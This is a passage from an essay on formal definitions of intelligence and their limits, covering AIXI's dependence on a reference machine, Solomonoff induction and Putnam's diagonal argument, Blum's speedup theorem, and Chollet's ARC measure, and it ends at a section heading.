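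A badly chosen machine can make AIXI behave stupidly even when AIXI is designed for that machine. Leike and Hutter describe how to construct such a machine from any program, such as one that does nothing. The machine gives the most weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does what the program would do, but gives no reward ever again once the agent does anything else. Using these weights, AIXI copies the program unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns whether deviating would really end its rewards, because it would have to deviate to find out. If the program predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, so does AIXI, which is worse than guessing at random.

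An AIXI built for a bad reference machine can therefore get almost the lowest possible score on a good one. Conversely, every program gets almost the highest possible score on some machine. Hutter, who invented AIXI, and Leike conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is optimal only relative to a reference machine, which undermines the main claim made for it.

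Hutter had also proved AIXI optimal in a sense that did not depend on one set of weights. No other agent dominates it, meaning that none does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every agent. If two agents ever act differently, some environment leads them to the point where they differ and then rewards only the first, and another does the same for the second. Across all computable environments, dominance therefore ranks no agent above any other, including an agent that does nothing.

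*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, adds that some agents certainly do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it. Hibbard gives driving as an example, saying he would not want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI.

### Attempts to remove the choice

The machines in these examples are contrived, so an obvious reply is to allow only natural ones. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows that the measure needs a constraint of this kind to be unbiased. However, it is hard to decide which machines count as natural.

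Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example by capping its number of states and symbols. That would exclude many contrived machines, but plenty of simple ones would remain, and the choice among them could still change how much mazes count relative to card games.

Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another. In his scheme, as Leike and Hutter describe it, one machine is more likely to simulate another if the translator between them is short. This process doesn't settle into a stable pattern, so it can't show how much weight each machine should get.

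We could also accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. We would still have to choose the standard, and Leike and Hutter's figures suggest that the test would not exclude much. For example, one of their machines makes AIXI copy a program whenever AIXI expects a reward of more than 0.001 from doing so. Running the standard machine's programs on this machine takes at most 10 extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to include the program that AIXI copies, but a program that does nothing is very short.

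Another option is to choose a machine on which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 0.5. This fixes a point on the scale, much as setting the average IQ at 100 does, but it doesn't determine how much weight a maze should get in the overall score.

Some researchers have tried changing the agent instead. AIXI gets stuck because it explores too little, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts how a bad choice of weights provided a counterexample to the conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that explores more. Its average performance approaches the best still possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. To do this, it must try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet this standard after falling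 into a trap it cannot escape, because a very low reward may then be the best still possible.

These results show that no mathematical guarantee covers every reference machine. They leave open whether the machines researchers would actually choose give very different scores, which researchers could test. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random, testing agents in them and weighting the results by the length of each environment's program. Legg and Veness (2011) developed a practical approximation of the definition in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

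A large random sample of environments could be used to estimate performance across all of them, much as pollsters estimate the opinions of millions from a sample of a thousand. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody can list every environment, so any real test will be biased towards those it includes. With a large random sample, the more serious bias would come from the reference machine, which determines how likely each environment is to be drawn.

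### Levels without a top

Success in very hard environments also adds little to an agent's Legg–Hutter score. Because the weights add up to at most 1, a finite number of environments accounts for all but a tiny part of every agent's score. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard objects that easy environments therefore count for more than difficult ones. He sorts environments into levels of increasing difficulty and scores an agent by the hardest level it can pass.

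*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) describes a way to measure intelligence using a guessing game. On each turn, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor wins if the digits match, and the evader wins if they differ. The predictor has mastered an evader if it wins every turn from some point onwards. The levels of intelligence depend on how quickly the evader's computing time can grow as the game goes on.

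No predictor can master every evader. An evader with slightly more computing time than the predictor can run a copy of it to find its next choice, then do the opposite. A stronger predictor can master that evader, but an evader with still more computing time can escape the stronger predictor in the same way. Alexander and Hibbard note that for any predictor, it is easy to build another that masters all the same evaders and at least one more. Hibbard's scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on therefore have no upper limit.

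Legg and Hutter's scores stay below 1, but the two measures agree that every program normally has a possible superior.

Hibbard's measure also depends on arbitrary choices. He defined the levels using one published list of mathematical functions, and the boundaries could fall elsewhere with another list. No program can compute the scores in general, or even determine which of any two predictors scores higher. The game tests only prediction. Alexander and Hibbard admit that someone could measure a general AI by its chess rating instead. They prefer the prediction game because prediction seems closely connected to intelligence and skill at it has no upper limit.

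The measure also can't distinguish between predictors that pass every level. Some computing times eventually outgrow those at every level, and a predictor with that much time passes them all and scores infinity. An evader that copies this predictor can still beat it, so a better predictor exists with the same infinite score.

### Are there enough numbers?

The ordinals are numbers that continue after infinity. They begin 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and after all of these come ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more. In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) suggests that we may need something like them to measure intelligence, because ordinary numbers have a property that intelligence may lack: if we keep taking steps of at least a fixed size, we eventually pass any ordinary number.

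Suppose there is an endless series of agents, each significantly smarter than the last, and another agent, Y, that is significantly smarter than all of them. If "significantly smarter" means scoring at least one point higher, the scores in the series eventually exceed any number, including Y's score. Some agents in the series would then score higher than Y, even though Y is smarter than all of them.

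For example, programs given an input of size n may take n steps, n², n³ and so on, with each running time growing much faster than the last. A program that takes 2^n steps will eventually take longer than each of them. Predictors in Hibbard's game can form a similar series, with one predictor for each level and another that exceeds them all.

Alexander says only that general intelligence plausibly works this way, and he and Hibbard add that the opposite would be hard to prove. This is not much evidence, and we know of no such series of minds outside specially designed tasks.

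If there is an agent Y that is smarter than every agent in an infinite series, it threatens claims about how much smarter one agent is than another more than claims about which is smarter. We could still put every pair in the right order by scoring the agents in the series 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and giving Y a score of 2. In fact, ordinary numbers can represent any ranking of all computer programs, because we can arrange the programs in a numbered list. But the gaps between scores in the series would shrink towards zero, even though each agent is significantly smarter than the one before. The gaps between the agents' Legg–Hutter scores must also shrink towards zero, because infinitely many equal steps cannot fit between 0 and 1.

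### Capability and generality

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has tried to turn ideas like these into practical tests. In 2010 he and David Dowe proposed one, based on Kolmogorov complexity, for humans, animals and machines of any speed. They designed it to give a usable estimate whenever the examiner stopped it.

He has since distinguished how capable a system is from how general it is. Suppose a test has ten tasks at each of five levels of difficulty. System P solves every task at levels 1 to 3 and none above, while system Q solves six tasks at every level. Both solve 30 of the 50 tasks, but P is reliable up to a clear limit, while Q fails some easy tasks and solves some of the hardest.

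*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which Hernández-Orallo wrote with Fernando Martínez-Plumed, counts a system as more general when its results vary less among tasks of similar difficulty. P is perfectly general by this standard, but so is a system that fails every task, so generality can only supplement a measure of capability.

If a third system solves everything up to level 4, it dominates P. More generally, the more capable of two perfectly general systems dominates the other, so a single number is enough to rank such systems, and nobody has to choose weights for the tasks. A single number leaves out much more about jagged systems like today's AI models.

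All of this requires a way to measure difficulty. If a task's difficulty is measured by how many test-takers fail it, that difficulty changes when different people or programs take the test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by a team that includes Hernández-Orallo, tries to avoid this by rating what each task demands. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

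The method has 18 scales, with written instructions for rating tasks on each. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. A language model rates each task from 0 to 5 on every scale. For example, a question might need level 4 reasoning but only level 1 knowledge, so a system that knows plenty could still fail it. Comparing these ratings with a system's successes and failures gives a profile of its abilities. Researchers can then use the profile to predict how the system will do on new tasks, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.

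A level on such a scale does not depend on which AI systems took the test, but it also doesn't show how a system compares with people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes tying each level to the share of the world's population that can answer questions at that level. This makes the levels easier to interpret, but it brings back the comparison with a human group that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. The paper has results only from particular groups of people, so it uses a language model to estimate how everyone else would do. These estimates may be poor for people who differ greatly from those tested.

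Hernández-Orallo's programme has become more practical by no longer trying to cover all possible environments. The 18 scales cover abilities that researchers thought worth measuring, and they produce a profile instead of a total. To get a single number from that profile, someone would again have to decide how much each ability counts.

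## Is there a best possible predictor?

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, learns about its environment through Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that optimal intelligence may be just optimal prediction combined with optimal decisions, and argue that Solomonoff's method provides the optimal prediction. If they are right, Solomonoff induction is the best possible predictor, but no computer can run it, and there is no best predictor among those that computers can run.

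In the usual test, a sequence of 0s and 1s appears one digit at a time, and before each digit the predictor gives the probability that it will be a 1. Many other questions, such as whether the next raven will be black, can be put in the same form.

### Betting on every program at once

Solomonoff's method combines the predictions of all computable hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. A version with only three hypotheses shows how it works:

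- Every digit is 1 (weight 1/2).
- The digits alternate, starting with 1 (weight 1/4).
- The digits are tosses of a fair coin (weight 1/4).

Suppose the first two digits are 1 and 0, which eliminates the first hypothesis. These digits have a probability of 1 under the second hypothesis and 1/4 under the third. Multiplying by the weights gives 1/4 and 1/16, so alternation is now four times as likely as the coin. The mixture therefore gives the next digit a 90% chance of being 1. If the digits keep alternating, this rises to 97% after two more digits.

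A common way to score predictors is to give them a penalty of −log₂ p bits for each digit, where p is the probability they gave to the digit that occurred. The penalty is 1 bit if p was 50%, 2 bits if it was 25%, and zero if the predictor was certain of the right digit. These penalties add up to −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence. Our mixture gives the alternating sequence a probability of at least 1/4, the weight of that hypothesis, so its total penalty never exceeds 2 bits, however long the sequence gets.

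Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves the general rule that, on any sequence, a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most −log₂ of that hypothesis's weight. If a 20-bit program generates the sequence, its weight is about 2^(−20), so the total loss of Solomonoff's method is at most about 20 bits. Someone who always bets on the digit to which the method gives the higher probability will lose at most about 20 bets, even if the sequence never ends, because each lost bet adds at least 1 bit to the method's loss.

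Some computable sources involve chance, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. No method can predict every toss, but Solomonoff's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

### Why no program can do it exactly

Some programs print a few digits and then run forever without printing another, and no general method can identify all of them. So no program can list every computable hypothesis while leaving out the programs that get stuck. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous around 1970, solved this by keeping the stuck programs in the mixture. The probabilities that the next digit is 0 or 1 can then add up to less than 1, because there may be no next digit.

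A computer can now approximate the probability of any finite sequence from below, since running more programs for longer can only raise the total. But the chance that the next digit is a 1 is the probability of the digits so far followed by a 1, divided by the probability of the digits so far. The estimates of both can keep rising, so their ratio can go up or down. After an hour they might be 0.009 and 0.010, which gives a prediction of 90%, and after a year 0.009 and 0.030, which gives 30%. The ratio eventually settles on the right prediction, but we can't tell when it has.

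### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every method as general as Solomonoff's must have this defect. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam was attacking Rudolf Carnap's attempt to create a formal logic of induction. Putnam said that if Carnap succeeded, a machine following his rules would be the "cleverest possible" learning machine. Such a machine would have to be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern, but Putnam proved that no machine can meet both requirements.

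For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence of binary digits that it predicts no better than chance. A program can generate this sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the digits so far and adding the opposite of the digit it predicts. If the predictor gives probabilities, the program adds the digit to which it assigns a lower probability, or either digit if the probabilities are equal. The predictor is then wrong about every digit, or at best gives the right one a 50% chance.

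For example, predictor A predicts that the first digit will be 0 and that each later digit will repeat the one before. Writing the opposite of each prediction gives 101010…, one of the simplest patterns.

This weakness is easy to fix. Predictor B outputs 101010… until a digit doesn't match, then makes the same predictions as A. B gets all of 101010… right. It also learns every sequence A can learn, because each of those eventually differs from 101010…, and from then on B predicts what A would. But B has its own diagonal sequence, and so does a predictor C that fixes B in the same way.

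| Predictor | What it expects | Sequence it always gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 at first, then a repeat of the last digit | 101010… |
| B | 101010…, and otherwise the same as A | 010101… |
| C | 010101…, and otherwise the same as B | 110101… |

As in Hibbard's guessing game, for every predictor there is a better one, which can learn all the same sequences and at least one more. The better predictor can still make more mistakes on some sequences. On 000000…, for instance, A makes no mistakes and B makes one. But B makes at most one more mistake than A on any sequence, and on 101010… it avoids infinitely many mistakes that A makes.

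Combining many predictors doesn't help either. A mixture of a thousand predictors with equal weights has a total loss at most about 10 bits higher than that of the best one, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10. On the mixture's diagonal sequence, the mixture loses at least 1 bit per digit, or 10,000 bits after 10,000 digits. Each of the thousand predictors must therefore lose at least about 9,990 bits on this same computable sequence, which is hardly better than guessing with a coin.

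### Is any predictor universal?

Putnam thought that scientists could do what Carnap's machine could not, by using the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data and moving to the next when it fails. If someone proposes the true hypothesis, they will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that this method needs an outside source of hypotheses. If that source is a computer program, the method will miss some computable pattern, and if it is something more powerful, a mixture like Solomonoff's could use it too. Putnam's argument therefore applies to any method of prediction that a computer could simulate, which may include whatever human scientists do.

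A more modest goal is a predictor that does nearly as well as any other predictor we could have. By the bound above, a mixture of all computable predictors does this, but the mixture isn't computable, so we couldn't have it. Levin's version only seems to avoid this problem. His mixture belongs to the enlarged class of probability distributions it combines, but Sterkenburg points out that predictions are ratios of these probabilities, and the ratios are harder to compute than the probabilities themselves. Allowing predictors to use stronger, imaginary kinds of computer doesn't help, because a mixture of those predictors would need a still stronger computer. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

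Solomonoff and others have treated his method as a "gold standard" that real programs should approximate, for example by stopping the calculation after a fixed number of steps. Sterkenburg objects that any such program loses the guarantee of learning every computable pattern, which was the reason for admiring the method. He adds that every computable predictor approximates the method on some reference machine, so the advice to approximate it does not rule out any computable predictor.

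*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) identifies a related conflict between two defences of the method. Defenders answer the complaint that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary by saying that different choices lead to the same predictions in the long run, and the complaint that the method is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. They cannot give both replies, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the original.

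These objections undermine the claim to universality, but the loss bound is still useful. It holds for any mixture, including one small enough to run, as long as we compare the mixture only with the hypotheses in it.

### How complex a predictor has to be

No program can learn every computable sequence, and no short program can learn even all the reasonably simple ones. Legg showed the second result in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes.

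A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always expects 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, even if it begins with a million random digits. But a predictor that learns *every* sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of roughly n bits or more. This follows from the diagonal argument, because a program can produce a predictor's diagonal sequence by combining the predictor with a short, fixed piece of code that reverses its answers. The diagonal sequence of a 500-bit predictor therefore has a complexity of little more than 500 bits. The predictor can't learn that sequence, so it can't learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits.

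Legg also showed that little more than n bits is enough. Some programs of up to 1,000 bits print digits forever and others get stuck. The predictor needs only the number that print forever. To predict the next digit, it runs all the programs in parallel until that many have printed enough digits, then copies the next digit from one whose output matches the sequence so far. After some point, all its predictions are correct. Storing the number takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor is a fixed piece of code. However, no general method can compute the number.

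Beyond a certain complexity, no one can prove that such a predictor works. Legg proved that for any given system of axioms, there is a limit on n above which no particular program can be proved to learn all sequences of complexity up to n bits. He estimates the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment. Someone could still build a powerful predictor, but they might never be able to prove how powerful it is.

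Another of his results makes these limits less alarming. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps, once n is large enough. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n + 1) steps each, and copies the next digit from the first program, in a fixed order, that matches the data so far. Any program that generates a sequence this predictor can't learn must repeatedly take at least 2^n steps to produce the nth digit. For the 100th digit, that is about 10^30 steps, so such a sequence would be practically impossible for anyone to generate.

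Legg's short predictor would be far too slow to use. After 100 digits, it would have to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each. In practice, therefore, predictors differ mainly in what they can learn quickly, and we might hope that there is at least a best possible program for learning quickly.

### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. Levin's *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) states the theorem for yes-or-no questions. There is a computable question P such that, for any program that answers P(x) using t(x) units of computation, another answers it using at most a constant times log t(x). The theorem still holds if we replace the logarithm with any computable function that rises without limit, however slowly.

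We can construct such a P by numbering all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, then choosing P's answers one input at a time. On input x, program i gets a time limit equal to a tower of x − i twos (a tower of three twos is 2^(2^2), or 16). We find the first program from 0 to x that finishes within its limit and has not already been crossed off. We make P's answer the opposite of that program's answer, so that program is wrong on x, and then cross it off. If no program qualifies, P's answer is "no".

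Any program that answers P correctly must exceed its time limit on all but a finite number of inputs, or it would eventually get crossed off. If program 5 is correct, it must therefore take longer than a tower of x − 5 twos on every large input.

We can write a faster program than program 5 by avoiding the slowest part of the calculation, which is testing the low-numbered programs. The new program could store a table of when any of the first ten programs get crossed off, which needs at most ten entries. It would then test only program 10 onwards, for which the limits are towers of at most x − 10 twos. Even with the extra work of checking earlier inputs, it is vastly faster than program 5 on large inputs. A table for the first hundred programs would make it faster again, and so on without end.

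But there is no general way to produce these tables, because we can't always tell whether a program still on the list will get crossed off later. So although the faster programs exist, no procedure reliably finds them. P is also an artificial problem, constructed to prove this theorem. The theorem doesn't show that chess, translation or weather forecasting lacks a fastest program.

### Searching for the fastest program

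In 1973 Levin published a method called universal search, which is nearly the fastest possible for a large class of problems whose answers we can check quickly. One example is factoring a large number, since we can check the factors by multiplying them. Universal search runs all programs in parallel, giving a program of l bits a 2^(−l) share of the time, and stops when one of them produces an answer that passes the check (Hutter 2002, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*).

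If an l-bit program finds and checks the answer in t steps, universal search needs at most 2^l × t steps. If a 50-bit program took one second, universal search could take about 36 million years. But the factor of 2^50 does not grow with the numbers to be factored, so mathematically the search is within a constant factor of the best program.

Hutter extended this to any well-defined problem and avoided the huge multiplier. His algorithm spends 10% of its time looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within some time limit. It spends another 10% calculating those limits for the current input, and 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far. If a program provably solves the problem within t steps, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

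5 × t + d × (time needed to calculate t) + c

The numbers d and c depend on the program but not on the input. For example, we don't know whether a program can multiply two n × n tables of numbers in about n² log n steps. If one provably can, Hutter's algorithm will take at most about five times as long on large enough tables, even if nobody has found that program.

The difficulty is how large "large enough" has to be. Hutter's bound on c doubles with each extra bit in the proof. For a 1,000-bit proof, the bound is more than 10^300 steps, which no computer will ever finish.

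Neither method contradicts Blum's theorem. Universal search needs a quick way to check answers, and Blum's question P doesn't have one. Hutter's algorithm answers P, but by Blum's theorem some other program answers it far faster. If the proof system could prove this program correct, Hutter's algorithm would nearly match its speed, so no such proof exists. In the construction above, this happens when the axioms can't prove that the table of crossed-off programs is complete.

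Hutter also proved that one program can be both nearly the fastest and nearly the shortest of all those that provably solve a problem. So for a fixed problem, making the program longer adds little speed. But Legg showed that a predictor does have to be longer to learn every sequence up to a higher complexity.

### Where the improvements fall

For every computable predictor there is a better one, but it may be better only at predicting things that never happen. Carnap made a similar reply to Putnam, who wanted an inductive method to be able to learn, for instance, that the objects in the prime-numbered positions of a series are red. Carnap said that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to allow only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of the items just before it. That is too strict, because it excludes a sequence with 1s at positions 1, 4, 9 and 16, which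 many schoolchildren could continue. But Carnap was right that a method can ignore some computable patterns without being worse at science.

Diagonal sequences are more likely to come from an opponent than from nature. If a predictor is fast, its diagonal sequence is easy to compute, because each digit takes only one run of the predictor. The evaders in Hibbard's game win this way. A predictor could protect itself by tossing a coin that its opponent can't see. It would then win half the time on average, but could do no better against that opponent.

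Even an endless series of real improvements may add up to very little. Predictor A learns infinitely many sequences, so we can't measure B's advantage by counting how many each learns. We could instead weight sequences by their simplicity, as the Legg–Hutter measure weights environments, and score predictors by the total weight of the sequences they learn. Predictors A, B, C and their successors would then keep improving forever, but none could score more than 1. Once a predictor has learned every sequence that a program of up to 1,000 bits can generate, each remaining sequence would add less than 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301), to its score.

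Other predictors can also outperform Solomonoff's method only by a limited amount. On a sequence generated by a 20-bit program, the method's total log loss is at most about 20 bits, so no other predictor can beat it by more than that. On the tosses of a fair coin, a predictor that always assigns heads a 50% probability can expect a slightly lower loss, but its total advantage has a similar limit because a short program describes a fair coin.

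## Which definitions of intelligence have a maximum, and where does it lie?

Whether intelligence has a maximum depends on how we define it. Prediction is similar, in that nobody can write the best predictor for every computable sequence, but the best predictor for a single known source may be easy to write. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has a maximum, which AIXI reaches, while Hibbard's levels have no upper limit. Under other definitions the maximum lies elsewhere, and under a few of them people are at or near it.

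### Predicting and choosing

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A predictor that always gives heads a 50% chance has a log loss of 1 bit per toss. Giving heads a 60% chance lowers the average loss to 0.91 bits, and 70% lowers it to 0.88, which no predictor can beat in the long run. This minimum is the coin's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If intelligence means low prediction loss, it has a maximum for this coin, and a predictor can get very close to it by counting heads over enough tosses.

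People are further from the maximum when they predict text. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon used people's guesses to estimate the entropy of English, which limits how well any predictor can do, at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The exact limit is still unknown. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next word or word fragment.

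A predictor can have close to the lowest possible average loss, in bits per letter, and still lack a great deal of ability. For example, a web page might print a 600-digit number followed by its two 300-digit prime factors. A predictor that cannot factor the number has a loss of almost 1,000 bits on the first factor, while one with unlimited computing power has almost no loss. Averaged over a billion letters of other text, the difference is about a millionth of a bit per letter.

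In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested measuring a mind by its optimisation power, which is −log₂ of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Choosing the best of 1,024 options scores 10 bits, and choosing one of the best 32 scores at least 5. No mind can score more than 10 bits on that set, but a larger set would allow a higher score.

Optimisation power measures how many options a choice beats, not by how much. A round trip through 12 towns has 19,958,400 possible routes, so finding the shortest scores about 24 bits. A traveller whose route is just inside the best thousandth scores only about 10 bits, but may drive only a few kilometres further than the shortest route.

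### The best program for a machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) accounts for the limits of real computers. It defines a program as bounded optimal if no other program on the same machine would do better in the same environment. A machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one must be bounded optimal.

Suppose six letters a second arrive at a sorting machine that has two possible programs. The quick one reads a letter in a tenth of a second and gets 90% right, while the careful one takes twice as long and gets 98% right. The quick program handles every letter and sorts 5.4 a second correctly. The careful one handles only five a second and sorts 4.9 correctly, so the quick program is bounded optimal. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program can handle every letter and sorts 5.88 a second correctly,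 so the maximum is higher and a different program reaches it. But no machine can sort more than six letters a second, because only six arrive.

The human brain may perform well below the best that its hardware allows. Its connections between neurons, called synapses, number around 10^14 and can be arranged in far too many ways for anyone to search. Evolution tried only a tiny fraction of them. Even the best possible arrangement of a human brain would not set the limit for a larger machine.

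### Chollet's conversion rate

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is a poor sign of intelligence in machines. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so we can infer that they would learn other things well. A chess program's skill may come from the researchers who wrote it or from a huge amount of practice. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and calls it "a conversion rate" between information and the ability to handle new situations. He doesn't claim this is the only valid definition.

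His formula is, in words,

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × expected value of (generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience))]

The value of a task is how much we care about it, and skill is the level we require. The other terms compare everything with the shortest program that reaches that level, which Chollet calls a solution. Suppose it is 1,000 bits long:

- Priors are the share of those bits that the system already has when it starts.
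- Experience is the relevant new information that it receives during training, divided by the same 1,000 bits. If a slow learner has to see something three times before absorbing it, all three times count.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing if we have the system as it was at the start and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. It lies between 0 and 1.

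Chollet explains generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right, but it is longer than the simplest rule. A program that handles new cases can therefore need to be longer than one that only fits the examples already seen.

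Take one task whose value times skill is 1 and whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6. A fast learner with priors of 0.2 needs 0.8 of experience, so it scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. A learner with the same priors that needs three times as much experience, 2.4, scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 2.4), or about 0.23. If a learner reaches the required skill in only half of its training runs, its expected score is halved. For a program that could already do the task perfectly, the generalisation difficulty would be near zero, and so would the score.

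### Is there an optimality bound?

Chollet's 2019 paper does not give a highest possible score. In a later post, he rejects the idea that intelligence is an unbounded quantity like height. He calls it a conversion ratio "with an optimality bound" and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which eventually brings only marginal gains. According to Towell, who quotes and criticises the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet also thinks people are already close to the bound.

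The ratio of generalisation difficulty to priors plus experience has a bound if a learner cannot produce more information than it takes in. If a solution contains 1,000 bits of information and the learner guesses none of them, priors and experience must supply all 1,000. Their total, as a fraction of the information in the solution, is then at least 1. Since generalisation difficulty is at most 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1.

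The formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a lock opens with either of two unrelated random codes, one of 100 digits and one of 101, and training gives no clue to either. A system with the longer code built in will open the lock immediately. But the formula compares the system's priors with the shortest solution, the 100-digit code, and the system has no information about that code. Its priors and experience therefore both count as close to zero, and its score is enormous, even though Chollet designed the measure to give low scores to systems with built-in answers. Longer codes could raise the score further.

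The choice of programming language causes more trouble. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, gives an example in which the shortest solution is 100 bits long and only 1 bit is missing after training, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the two numbers become 1,000,100 and 1,000,001, and the difficulty rises to almost 1. The learner's score changes even more. Priors and experience are calculated from differences between program lengths, so the extra million bits cancel out, but the formula then divides those differences by the length of the solution. If priors and experience total 1 in the first language, they total about 0.0001 in the second, and the score rises from 0.01 to about 10,000.

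Gurevich accepts that we could fix one sensible language, but no program can even estimate these lengths to within a fixed error. He doubts that the mathematics matters much to Chollet's approach, and he seems to be right. The idea that a learner can waste more or less of its information holds despite these problems, and it suggests a maximum. But without a working formula, nobody can calculate how close people are to it.

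### People, machines and ARC

Towell accepts that people are close to the bound on learning from few examples, and cites results on ARC, Chollet's set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to make the puzzles require only knowledge that people have from birth or soon after, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Towell says that people score about 85% and AI systems significantly less.

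AI systems have caught up with people on the original version. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% when given a very large amount of computing power. Even when people were ahead, this was weak evidence that they were near a maximum, because they could outperform the AI systems of the time and still be far below the best possible performance.

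ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests efficiency more directly. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions and scores how efficiently it solves them compared with people. Even a high score would not establish how the system would do on Chollet's formula, which would also count everything it learned in training. And because scores stop at 100%, which a system would reach by matching people's efficiency in every game, they can't show whether it learns faster than people do.

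### Notebooks and working memory

Towell's main objection to Chollet is that tools don't expand working memory. Chollet argues that people can get most of machines' advantages in speed, memory and recall through tools such as notebooks and databases. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can still think about only around seven at a time, and so would miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together.

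A mind that can consider only a few things at once can still solve some problems that depend on many. Suppose eight switches control a lamp, which is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Seeing only seven of them doesn't help us work out whether the lamp is on. But a person can find the answer by checking all eight one by one and remembering only whether the number up so far is odd or even, and the same method works for 500 switches. Discovering the rule could be much harder, and a mind that could consider more switches at once might have an advantage there.

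Towell's example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures from interactions among far more parts than a person can keep in mind. Its performance shows that people are far below the limit of skill at this task. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had already worked out, so its success is little evidence about whether people or AI systems need less information to learn.

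Towell also argues from the no-free-lunch theorem that people are close to the bound only on the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. He concludes that "there is no roundest ball". This disagrees with Chollet less than it seems to, because Chollet's measure already depends on a chosen set of tasks. Each set could still have its own maximum, and people could be close to it on some sets and far from it on others.

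### What a body can learn

Michael Timothy Bennett also relates the maximum to hardware in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024). He criticises theories like AIXI for treating a mind as pure software, because what a program does depends on the machine that runs it. In his theory, a system's body determines which distinctions it can make. The best learner with that body chooses the "weakest" rule that fits its experience, roughly the one that covers the most cases.

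For example, a robot might find that two red buttons on the left wall work and a blue one doesn't. "Red buttons work" and "red buttons on the left wall work" both fit what it found, and the first is weaker. A robot that can't see colour could not form either rule, however well it was programmed.

Bennett proves that choosing the weakest rule gives the best chance of success on new tasks if all tasks are equally likely. That assumption is doubtful, for the same reasons that the no-free-lunch theorems are a poor guide to the real world. He concludes that artificial general intelligence will be more limited than theorists have supposed. It will certainly be more limited than AIXI, which needs no hardware. But the bound differs from body to body, and the argument does not show that a machine's bound is lower than a person's.

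### Are people already at the top?

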